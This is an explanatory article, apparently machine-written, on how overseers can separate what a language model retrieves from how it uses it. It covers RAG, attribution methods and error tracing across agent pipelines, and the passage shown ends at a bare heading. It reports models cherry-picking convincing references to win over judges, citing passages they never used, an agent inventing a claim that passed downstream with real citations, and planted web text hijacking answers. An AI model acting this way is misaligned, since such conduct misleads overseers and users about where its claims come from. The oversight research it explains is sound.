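# Separating what a language model retrieves from how it uses what it retrieved

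## The two steps and why an overseer would separate them

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of existing writing to produce text one small piece at a time. People use these models to look things up, summarise evidence and make recommendations. Each of these tasks involves two steps. The *retrieval step* is the part of the computation that brings in a piece of information, and the *use step* is the part that turns that information into a conclusion, an answer or an action.

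An overseer is anyone responsible for checking what a model does, such as a developer testing it before release or a doctor reading its summary of a drug trial. Overseers mostly see a finished answer, which combines what the model retrieved with how it used it. Whether checking the two steps separately would work better depends largely on where the information came from.

### Where the information comes from

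A language model can retrieve information from an external search, its context or its weights. In an external search, the model or a program around it sends a query to a search engine or database and gets back text the model did not have. The *context* is all the text the model has for the present answer, including the question, any instructions, the earlier conversation and any search results. The *weights* are the billions of numbers fixed by training. They hold many facts, but not in a form anyone can simply read. *Parametric recall* means producing information from the weights rather than from the context.

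These overlap, because a search result reaches the model only through its context. A searched-for fact is therefore retrieved twice, first when the search engine picks the passage and again when the model picks the fact out of it. Recall from the weights is also retrieval, and it can fail even when the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, separating facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but failed to produce. In the leading models, failed recall was the main obstacle to getting facts right.

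The standard way to join a search to a model is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system places relevant passages in the model's prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the split into the mathematics. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network converted each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers), and another converted the question into a vector of the same kind. The handful of chunks whose vectors best matched the question's went to a text-writing model, the generator. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was

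P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the retrieval step and the second is the use step. Many later systems are simpler. They paste all the passages into one prompt and let the model read them together, and then no number in the system records how much each passage counted.

### One answer, four routes

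In an invented example, a user asks what year the Veldan Bridge opened, and a search returns two passages. Passage A, from a county history, contains "The Veldan Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." Passage B, from a page about river transport, contains "The last Veldan ferry ran in 1931." The model correctly replies that the bridge opened in 1931 and cites passage A.

The model could have read the year in passage A and reported it. It could also have remembered the year from training and ignored both passages, adding the citation because passage A happened to agree. It could have misread, taking 1931 from the sentence about the ferry, and been right only because the ferry stopped in the year the bridge opened. Or it could have guessed 1931 as a plausible year, perhaps because its weights hold nothing about this bridge but a good deal about when towns of that size built bridges.

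A model's answer and citation can be the same whether it took the answer from a retrieved document or already knew it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Germany as an example. A model that reads "Berlin" in a document will give the same answer, and cite the same document, as a model that already knew it.

An overseer who has only one correct answer cannot tell which of these models produced it, but the models will differ on later questions. If the county historian corrects passage A to 1932, a model that reads the passage will follow the correction, while one that answers from memory will not. A model that takes its dates from ferries will get the next bridge wrong, and one that guesses will get most of them wrong.

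### What the split offers

An overseer who has never heard of the Veldan Bridge would have to do research to find out whether 1931 is right. They can check whether 1931 follows from passage A in a few seconds, and anyone else who checks will reach the same answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) relied on this difference in *WebGPT*, where they trained a model to search the web and quote what it found. They argue that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging an arbitrary claim, and that it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for, so judges agree more often. Anyone could also inspect the record of the model's browsing.

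Separating the steps lets an overseer check each one. They can log the retrieved passages and judge them before the model reaches a conclusion, so the conclusion can't bias that judgement. For example, they can ask whether the county history is reliable and whether it is about the right bridge. Then they can keep the passages fixed and check the conclusion, either by running the same passages through a second model or by rewording the question to see whether the year changes. Some benchmarks, including *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), now apply the same principle by scoring the two abilities separately.

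Separating the two steps is overkill for a question about a bridge, but the argument for it gets stronger as answers get harder to check from the outside. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, uses the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. Nobody can look up the right answer for a particular person. But someone can go through the studies a system found, check whether each was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled the person asking, discard the ones that fail, and only then read the summary. Ought argues for supervising steps like these directly, instead of training a system on whether its final answers look good.

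Checking the quoted passages is not enough if the retrieval step is slanted. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own procedure rewarded the model for cherry-picking references that judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly. If four other local histories date the bridge to 1930 and the model quotes only the county history, which gives a different date, every check on that passage will still pass. The log therefore has to include everything the search returned, not only what the model quoted.

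The other problem is that a component's label may not describe what it does. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a part that looks like a model of the game's dynamics. Its designers trained all the parts together to win games, so this part only has to be useful to the others and need not represent the dynamics in a way a person would recognise. Lewis and colleagues' system may have a similar problem. They started with a retriever already trained to find passages containing answers, but then tuned it jointly with the generator, with no direct signal about which passage was the right one. This training rewards the retriever for choosing passages that make the right answer more likely, which is close to, but not the same as, choosing passages that are good evidence.

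### What has to hold

For the split to help, three things have to be true of the system.

To separate the two steps, an overseer has to be able to see the retrieval. A search log shows it, but when a model recalls a date such as 1931 from its parameters, nothing in the transcript shows that it did so. The context is a middle case, because an overseer can see every word of it but not which words influenced the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *ProvenAI* that a model that receives ten passages and cites two may still be influenced by the other eight, and they treat retrieved, cited and influential evidence as separate things to record.

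The hard requirement is that nothing else may contribute to the answer. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from users, and it was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages. But they also found that the system could start relying on memory in the middle of a phrase. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, it drew heavily on one passage for the word "Sun" and on no passage in particular for the rest of the title. Without retrieval, the generator could finish the title from its first two words.

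Newer models have the same problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that models often ignore the context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that all six models tested gave citations for claims that came from memory.

The condition is impossible to meet literally, because a model needs its weights to read English and to know that "opened to traffic" is what the user was asking about. But an overseer can reasonably want the model to use no other facts *about the bridge*. Even then, the two steps can overlap. If passage A had put the opening "two years after the Wall Street Crash", the model would have had to recall that the crash was in 1929 to reach 1931, so the use step would have included a retrieval step.

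Finally, the conclusion has to depend on the retrieved material in a way that somebody can test. The obvious test is to change the passages and ask again. Here is what should happen to the bridge answer, if the model keeps to the route it took the first time:

| How the model got 1931 | Passage A now has 1947 | Passage B now has 1947 | Both passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read passage A | 1947 | 1931 | No basis for an answer |
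| Remembered it | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Misread passage B | 1931 | 1947 | No basis for an answer |
| Guessed | Some plausible year | Some plausible year | Some plausible year |

A model that read passage A may still answer 1931 from memory after the passage is removed, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the passage had no effect. A changed answer is better evidence that the model depended on the passage, though a model can also change its answer because the edited text looks odd.

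### Support and influence

A source can support a claim without having led the model to make it. The usual terms come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which calls a source *corroborative* if it supports the claim and *contributive* if it influenced the model's output.

Corroboration is a relation between two pieces of text. If a different model or a person had written that the Veldan Bridge opened in 1931, passage A would support the sentence just as well. Contribution always concerns a particular model and depends on what would have happened otherwise. Worledge and colleagues define it for training documents by comparing the model with one trained without the document. For RAG, they suggest in an appendix comparing the output with what it would have been if the source had not been in the context.

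We must also define what counts as a different output. One option is to measure how much less likely the original wording becomes, which is easy to compute but ignores meaning. Worledge and colleagues propose counting a source as contributive when the new output no longer supports the original claim. By this test, passage A contributed if removing it changed "1931" to "the early 1930s", but not if removing it changed "1931" to "nineteen thirty-one".

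In all four versions of the bridge story, passage A corroborates the answer, but it contributes to the answer only when the model reads it. When the model misreads the ferry sentence, passage B contributes to the answer without corroborating it. A checker that compares the claim with the cited passage will approve all four versions.

Does an overseer need to know about influence at all? There is a fair case for not bothering. Someone who wants to know when the bridge opened can look at passage A, see 1931 and get on with their day. Abbas and colleagues object that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power, but this seems too strong. The county history is evidence about the bridge regardless of what the model did with it. (The exception is a model that hunts for a passage to match its answer and skips the ones that disagree. It will nearly always find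 agreement, and the agreement is worth little.)

If the model never used passage A, the passage provides no evidence about the model. An overseer who spot-checks fifty answers and approves a thousand is assuming that the other 950 were produced in the same way, so it matters whether the cited passages influenced the answers. Wallat and colleagues, who call a citation faithful only when the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it, give another reason to care about influence. In law and medicine, the documents are long and difficult, so checking support is hard, and readers rely on the model to have used the document properly as well as on the document itself.

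### The parts of a model, and two tools

Some tests of influence work from the outside, by changing text. Others go inside the model, and for those a few parts need names.

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one. (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum".) A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is the *residual stream* at that token's position. Part of what a layer adds comes from *attention*, which brings in information from the residual streams at earlier positions. Attention uses many *attention heads*, each with its own pattern of which positions it draws on. The rest comes from an *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each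 position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run can draw only on the weights and the text in the prompt, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for readers without a technical background.

In the bridge example, the "1931" in passage A may be hundreds of tokens before the point where the model writes the year, and only attention can carry it forward. If the model remembers the year instead, it doesn't need to carry it from the passage. But remembering still requires attention to combine the words of the bridge's name, so active attention heads alone don't show that the model was reading.

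*Activation patching* tests what a particular internal state does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, which are the vectors that the model's parts produce. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information travels.

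The map depends on the choice of prompts. If the first prompt were the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the experiment would locate where the model tracks language and would reveal nothing about landmarks. For the bridge, the natural pair is two copies of the same prompt that differ only in the year in passage A, 1947 in the first and 1931 in the second. Any activation from the first run that makes the model answer 1947 in the second must have carried the year the model read.

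Patching can also run in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Copying a state from a broken run into a working one tests whether the original state is necessary for the answer. If either of two components could produce the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither mattered. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the original. The passage and the model's memory can back each other up in the same way. A model that can both read 1931 in the passage and recall it from memory will still answer 1931 after losing either one.

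Patching requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack. With such access, Variengien and Winsor (2025) found in *Look Before You Leap* that middle layers tend to determine what a question asks for and late layers tend to retrieve it from the context. This is more a division within retrieval than one between retrieval and use.

The other tool is a way of grading detectors. Many tests produce a score instead of a verdict, such as one that should be high when an answer came from memory. Researchers summarise how well such scores work with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which medicine uses to compare diagnostic tests. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and the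 same definition applies here. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two remembered answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three read answers scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The remembered answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be too unreliable to use, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positives are. If 5 answers in 100 come from memory, a detector that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 95 will raise 23 flags, 19 of them false.

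## Finding whether retrieval or use caused an error

When a system logs its searches, an overseer can often find out whether retrieval or use caused a wrong answer. They take a batch of questions with known answers and, without seeing the model's answers, decide whether the passages retrieved for each question contain enough to answer it. Then they mark each of the model's answers right or wrong.

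Suppose the Veldan Bridge question is one of 100 about when bridges opened, with these invented results:

| | Right | Wrong | Still wrong with ideal passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages sufficient | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| Passages not sufficient | 9 | 21 | 6 |

The last column comes from running the 29 failed questions again. This time the overseer skips the search and gives the model passages that state the answer and contain little else.

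Without the rerun, an overseer would count 21 retrieval errors and 8 use errors. But 6 of the 21 stay wrong even with ideal passages, so those questions had both faults, and better search would have fixed only one. Ideal passages also correct 3 of the 8 use errors, which suggests that the model could read the date but missed it among the other passages. Better retrieval could therefore remove 18 errors and leave 11. Improving the search first makes sense, but it won't get this system past about 89 correct answers.

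An overseer has to be careful not to change anything else in the rerun. Swapping ten passages for one, for example, also makes the prompt much shorter. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) avoids this by always using five passages, in shuffled order, and changing only how many of them are good. Replacing two of the five with lookalikes that lacked the answer lowered exact matches only slightly, from 56.9% to 54.9% of the questions the model answered.

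### An early blame game

In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) filled in a version of this table with real results. They used 340 science questions that take several facts to answer. Each came with up to 25 statements, some necessary and the rest distracting. The retriever picked statements by their similarity to the question, which works poorly when the answer takes several steps. For example, to work out that Phobos is a moon, a model needs the facts that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets, neither of which mentions Phobos.

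The researchers told the retriever exactly how many statements each question needed. It still missed at least one in 290 of the 340 cases. Flan-T5, a small language model, then answered from whatever it had:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever missed a necessary statement | 54 | 236 |
| Retriever found them all | 17 | 33 |

The model was right 34% of the time with all the statements and 19% of the time without them. BehnamGhader and colleagues concluded that the retriever was more to blame, but their counts don't support this very well. The retriever usually failed, but if perfect retrieval had raised the success rate to 34% on every question, about 224 of the 269 errors would have remained.

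Some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the scoring relied on how many words an answer shared with the reference. In a related run, the researchers gave Flan-T5 a single statement that contained the answer and read 50 of its responses. Of these, 32% were correct despite a low score, and another 18% had no basis in the statement. Anyone diagnosing errors this way should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before blaming retrieval or use.

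The same rerun has given very different results for other systems. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests agents (models that decide what to search for and when to stop) on hard questions with a fixed collection of documents. GPT-4.1 got 14.58% right with a standard keyword search and 93.49% when it received the relevant documents directly, so nearly all its errors came from retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer failed on 85–100% of the questions they couldn't answer alone, even when given a passage containing the answer, so most of these errors came from use.

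Pandey's figure probably overstates the problem, because the study counted any passage containing the text of the answer as ideal. By that rule, the page about the Veldan ferry would count because it contains "1931". Looser scoring also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. But when given a passage containing the answer, this model got only 58.4% of the questions right that it had answered correctly without one. An overseer should therefore rerun the successes as well as the failures, since the ideal passages may turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

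### When the passages are not enough

The table depends on someone deciding which passages are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context containing only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The judge doesn't need to know the true answer, so an overseer can apply the test to live questions as well as old exam questions.

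Joren and colleagues automated the test by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to break each question into smaller ones, answer those and give a verdict. They compared its verdicts with human labels for 115 question-context pairs. With one worked example in the prompt, the verdicts matched 93% of the labels. Searching the context for the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer, matched 81%.

An accuracy of 93% is good, but it means about 7 labels in 100 are wrong. The bridge table's cell for wrong answers from sufficient passages has only 8 cases, so a few bad labels could change the diagnosis. Cases in small cells are worth rereading by hand.

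The researchers also split the wrong answers in two, separating models that declined to answer from models that gave a false answer. These are the percentages for three of the leading models of 2024 on the human-labelled questions:

| Model | Context | Right | Declined | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| | Insufficient | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
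| | Insufficient | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| | Insufficient | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

A model should usually decline to answer when the passages are insufficient, but these models often didn't. Having passages seems to make a model more willing to answer. In another comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. So a false answer from insufficient passages often involves two failures, because the search missed the evidence and the model answered anyway. Fixing the search will make the second failure less common but won't eliminate it.

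On three public sets of questions, the leading models also gave right answers 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of this. Some questions had only two possible answers, so the model could guess. In other cases, the passages supplied part of what the model needed and it knew the rest. Blocking every answer with an insufficient context would lose all these right answers. The researchers instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of its answers that were right by 2–10%.

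A yes-or-no label is also too coarse for questions that the passages only partly cover. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions. If a user asks when the Veldan Bridge opened and who designed it, and the county history gives only the opening date, the model should answer the first half and decline the second.

A sufficient passage can also be wrong. If the county history had misprinted the year as 1913, it would still support a plausible answer. A model that read it correctly would answer 1913, and the table would record a use error. Comparing the wrong answer with both the passage and the correct answer will reveal that the error came from the passage.

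### Blame within a team of agents

Deep-research systems write long reports with citations and often divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Some systems add a planner, which drafts an outline. One agent's use step produces the next agent's input, so a mistake can pass through several agents before a reader sees it.

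Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace these mistakes by checking each agent against only the material it received. For a given sentence, a language model acting as judge works through these steps:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It drops the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
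3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence carries over. If these aren't enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

An agent that accurately repeats a false claim passes this test. The tracer then tests the agent that supplied the claim, and keeps moving back until it finds an error or reaches a raw document.

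To check the judge, the researchers sampled 50 sentences from AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia. Two graduate students labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge matched the final labels on 76% of the sentences.

The results for AI-Q depend a great deal on what one counts:

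| Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22.0% | None |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes most often, but the tracing method attributed most errors to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's bad sentences never reached the report. Another is that the method starts from the final report and stops at the first failing agent it finds. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was the last agent to fail, and some of those sentences may already have been bad.

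About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model in every role, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than its role, though they didn't test this by swapping models.

They also give an example in which a searcher summarised some news pages about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share data that none of the pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with links to the pages, and the orchestrator put it in the report, so readers saw a false claim with citations to real articles.

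The diagnosis led to two repairs to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw extracts from the web pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so both gains are promising but far from certain.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied retrieval and use separately in a simpler agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks took its question from a real paper, and the correct sources were the papers that paper cited, all of which were in the collection the agent searched. Chaganti measured *faithfulness*, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, and *coverage*, which is faithfulness multiplied by the share of the correct sources that the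 agent cited.

Showing the model the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400 raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58, but raised coverage only from 0.18 to 0.22. The search found only 43% of the correct sources, and the model cited about 92% of those, so it cited about 40% of the correct sources (0.43 × 0.92) however much of each one it saw. Faithfulness also reached 0.58 when Chaganti skipped the search and supplied the correct sources.

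In Chaganti's study, supplying the correct sources raised coverage to just 0.33, because the model cited about 60% of them and still made many unsupported claims. With the original search, coverage would have reached about 0.40 if every cited claim had been sound. Better use of sources therefore seems able to improve coverage too, although Chaganti concludes that only better retrieval can do so once the model sees enough text.

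The rise in faithfulness is better supported, since a second automated checker also detected it. But the study used only one model and one random seed. The first 400 characters of a paper are also mostly its title and abstract, so the benefit may have come from giving the model a different part of the paper rather than more of it.

This result also shows a gap in the two-by-two table. The search had found the extra text, but the system cut it before the model could read it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts such cases separately as *packing failures*. An overseer should judge sufficiency from the text that reached the model, to avoid blaming the model for these failures. Putting everything in the prompt doesn't always help. In the same analysis, answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse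 with more. In *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, models with every entry in their context averaged only 14.8%.

### When one search shapes the next

The table works best when a system searches once and then answers. An agent that searches several times uses each result to decide what to look for next. If it misreads a page and concludes that the Veldan Bridge is in the wrong county, its next search will return useless passages, and the log will appear to show a retrieval failure. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) therefore separates sensible queries that failed to find the evidence from queries that were misdirected by bad reasoning. Telling them apart requires reading the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what actually drove the search.

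In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested how hard it is to find the original fault. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly through a series of searches, planted a fault in one search and let the agent continue from there. Some faults removed the results or made them irrelevant, and others added a false or outdated claim. On questions that needed three searches, the agent still answered correctly more than 80% of the time, so a bad retrieval often caused no error in the final answer.

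When the agent failed, the fault was hard to locate. No method identified the right search more than 48% of the time when the fault was in the second or third search. One method was right for 91% of faults in the first search, but only because it selected the first search almost every time.

Repairing one search, keeping the others as they were and checking whether the answer becomes correct can point to the wrong search as the cause of an error. If the agent's first search identified the wrong bridge, its later searches were all about that bridge. Repairing only the first search doesn't fix the answer, because the later results are still about the wrong bridge. Repairing only the last search may fix it, which would wrongly suggest that the last search caused the error.

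The alternative is to repair one search and let the agent redo everything after it. Pothuru and colleagues compared the two approaches on another kind of fault, a single false fact in an otherwise relevant passage. When the fault was in the second search, keeping the other searches fixed located it in 59% of failures, while redoing the later steps located it in 14%. Redoing the later steps probably did badly because it tried repairing the earliest search first, and redoing everything after that search can also remove a fault in a later one. The samples are small, with 51 failures in that comparison, and the methods used the correct answer, which an overseer investigating a live system may not have.

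## Measuring which passages an answer depends on

An overseer can find out which passages an answer depends on, without knowing the right answer, by removing one passage, leaving everything else unchanged and measuring how much less likely the model's answer becomes. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave the name *context attribution* to the problem of scoring how much each part of the context influenced an answer. The scores measure how much a passage contributed to the answer, not whether it supports the answer, so a misread ferry sentence in the Veldan Bridge example should still score highly.

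### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is *leave-one-out*. For an answer R to a question Q with context C, the score of passage i is

score(i) = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without passage i)

The model first answers with the full context, and the overseer saves the exact wording. The overseer then removes passage i and has the model assign a probability to each token of the saved answer, rather than generate a new answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer without passage i.

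Suppose the answer "1931" has a probability of 0.90 when the model has every passage. Removing passage A, the county history, lowers the probability to 0.30, so passage A scores log 0.90 − log 0.30 = 1.10 (using natural logarithms). Removing passage B, the ferry page, lowers it only to 0.88, so passage B scores 0.02. The answer depends on passage A and hardly at all on passage B.

A score of 1.10 means the answer became three times less likely, so a fall in probability from 0.09 to 0.03 would also score 1.10. The score also doesn't show whether the model would have changed its answer. At 0.30, "1931" could still be the most likely year, so the probabilities are useful alongside the score.

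For a long answer, the overseer can score each statement separately, using its probability given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it.

Testing ten passages takes eleven runs, which is practical, but testing single sentences can take hundreds. In one set of questions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the contexts were Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

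### Removing many at random

ContextCite needs far fewer runs, because each one removes about half the context:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw a set of random masks. Each mask keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability.
3. For each mask, run the original answer through the model with the remaining sentences. Convert its probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
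4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
5. Read each sentence's weight in that model as its influence.

For the bridge, the fitted model might be

log-odds of "1931" = −1.05 + 3.04 × (A present) + 0.20 × (B present)

This reproduces the probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.88 above, and predicts 0.26 if both passages are missing. The weights measure changes in log-odds, so they are larger than the leave-one-out scores.

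In step 4, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a fitting method that sets most of the weights to zero. This makes sense if only a few sentences matter to any one statement, which they found was usually true. Because few sentences matter, the method also needs few masks. If k sentences out of d matter, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d, so a much longer context needs only a few more. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

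The ContextCite paper tested its scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other checked whether the scores could predict the effect of new random masks. With 32 masks, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on gradients, text similarity or attention. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most damaging removal, because leave-one-out measures that directly. Using up to 256 masks improved ContextCite's scores further.

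The method can also find text planted in a web page to hijack the model's answer. Depending on the model and the type of attack, the planted text got the highest score in 85% to 99% of successful attacks. The misses included attacks that changed only a detail. In one, a planted instruction made a model describe a pool player as famous for 10-ball. The rest of the answer still came from the genuine article, and the instruction ranked among the top three sources but not first.

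### Cheaper estimates, and one with a guarantee

Even 32 extra runs per answer is a lot for an overseer with thousands of answers to check. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores.

Caching made scoring about 1.6 times faster. A transformer's internal results at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so a run without passage 7 can reuse the work already done on passages 1 to 6.

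Another is to work down a hierarchy. With ten paragraphs, the overseer removes each in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores, and tests individual sentences only within those two. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97.

The biggest speedup comes from using a smaller model as a proxy to score the large model's answer. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was still 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer.

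Liu and colleagues judged their scores mainly by how well they matched exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT misses what leave-one-out misses. The small proxy model may add another error because it has stored fewer facts. It may need passage A for a date that the large model could have recalled. The average correlation can be high even when such cases occur.

The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) guarantees how accurate its scores are if the model meets a condition called stability. ContextCite and AttriBoT have no such guarantee.

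The method assigns each passage a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Raising the number gradually blocks the model's attention to that passage. The answer's log-probability is then a function φ of all these numbers, and leave-one-out requires the value of φ when one number is 1 and the rest are 0. Liaw and colleagues estimate these values from how φ behaves near the full context, where all the numbers are 0.

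The method expands φ as a Taylor series, with a constant, a term for each dial, terms for pairs of dials, and so on. One backward pass through the model gives all the single-dial terms exactly. There are too many higher terms to compute, so the method samples them. It moves all the dials together in a random direction and records how the slope for every passage changes. Each of these runs, called a *sketch*, gives some information about every passage. The method averages many sketches, then computes exact scores for the passages with the least reliable estimates.

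Stability means that the higher terms shrink quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of coefficients of degree r, its overall size has to satisfy

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the context. If this holds, then with 99% probability every score is within an error proportional to ε, and the number of model calls is at most proportional to

min{ n, √log(1/ε) / ε }

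where n is the number of passages. For a long enough context, the number of calls no longer depends on length at all. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better, apart from a constant factor.

The constants in the proof are large, though. For ε = 1/16 and 99% confidence, they require more than 13,000 sketches, so with fewer passages than that, it is simpler to remove them one by one. The guarantee matters most for scoring every token in a very long context.

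There is also little evidence that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tried the method on a 1-billion-parameter model with 12 passages, in an experiment they call "extremely minimal". They exactly scored passage 7, which contained the answer, and sketched only the other eleven, so the experiment barely tests stability for passages that strongly affect the answer.

### Turning removal into a reward

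Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to train a model to cite better. For a statement r that cites a set of sentences E, they compute two scores and add them:

necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C)

reward = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C without E)

If the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 with all the passages, 0.30 without passage A and 0.85 with passage A alone, citing passage A scores 1.10 for necessity and −0.06 for sufficiency. The reward is the sum of the two scores, 1.04, and calculating it requires no human labels.

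Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations for each statement an 8-billion-parameter model wrote, and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Citation F1 combines how fully the citations support the statements with how well they leave out irrelevant text. Training the model to prefer the highest-reward citations raised the score to 77.9, and sampling again after training raised it to 79.1.

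During training, the winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. When the researchers didn't correct for this, the model's citations nearly doubled in length and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When they padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences to remove the length advantage, F1 rose from 64.1 to 71.5.

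The F1 scores came from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited text supported each statement. They show that rewarding influence also improves support, but they don't measure influence. An overseer who trains a model on this reward should also check the model with a different test, because training has optimised the model for the reward.

### Using gradients instead of removals

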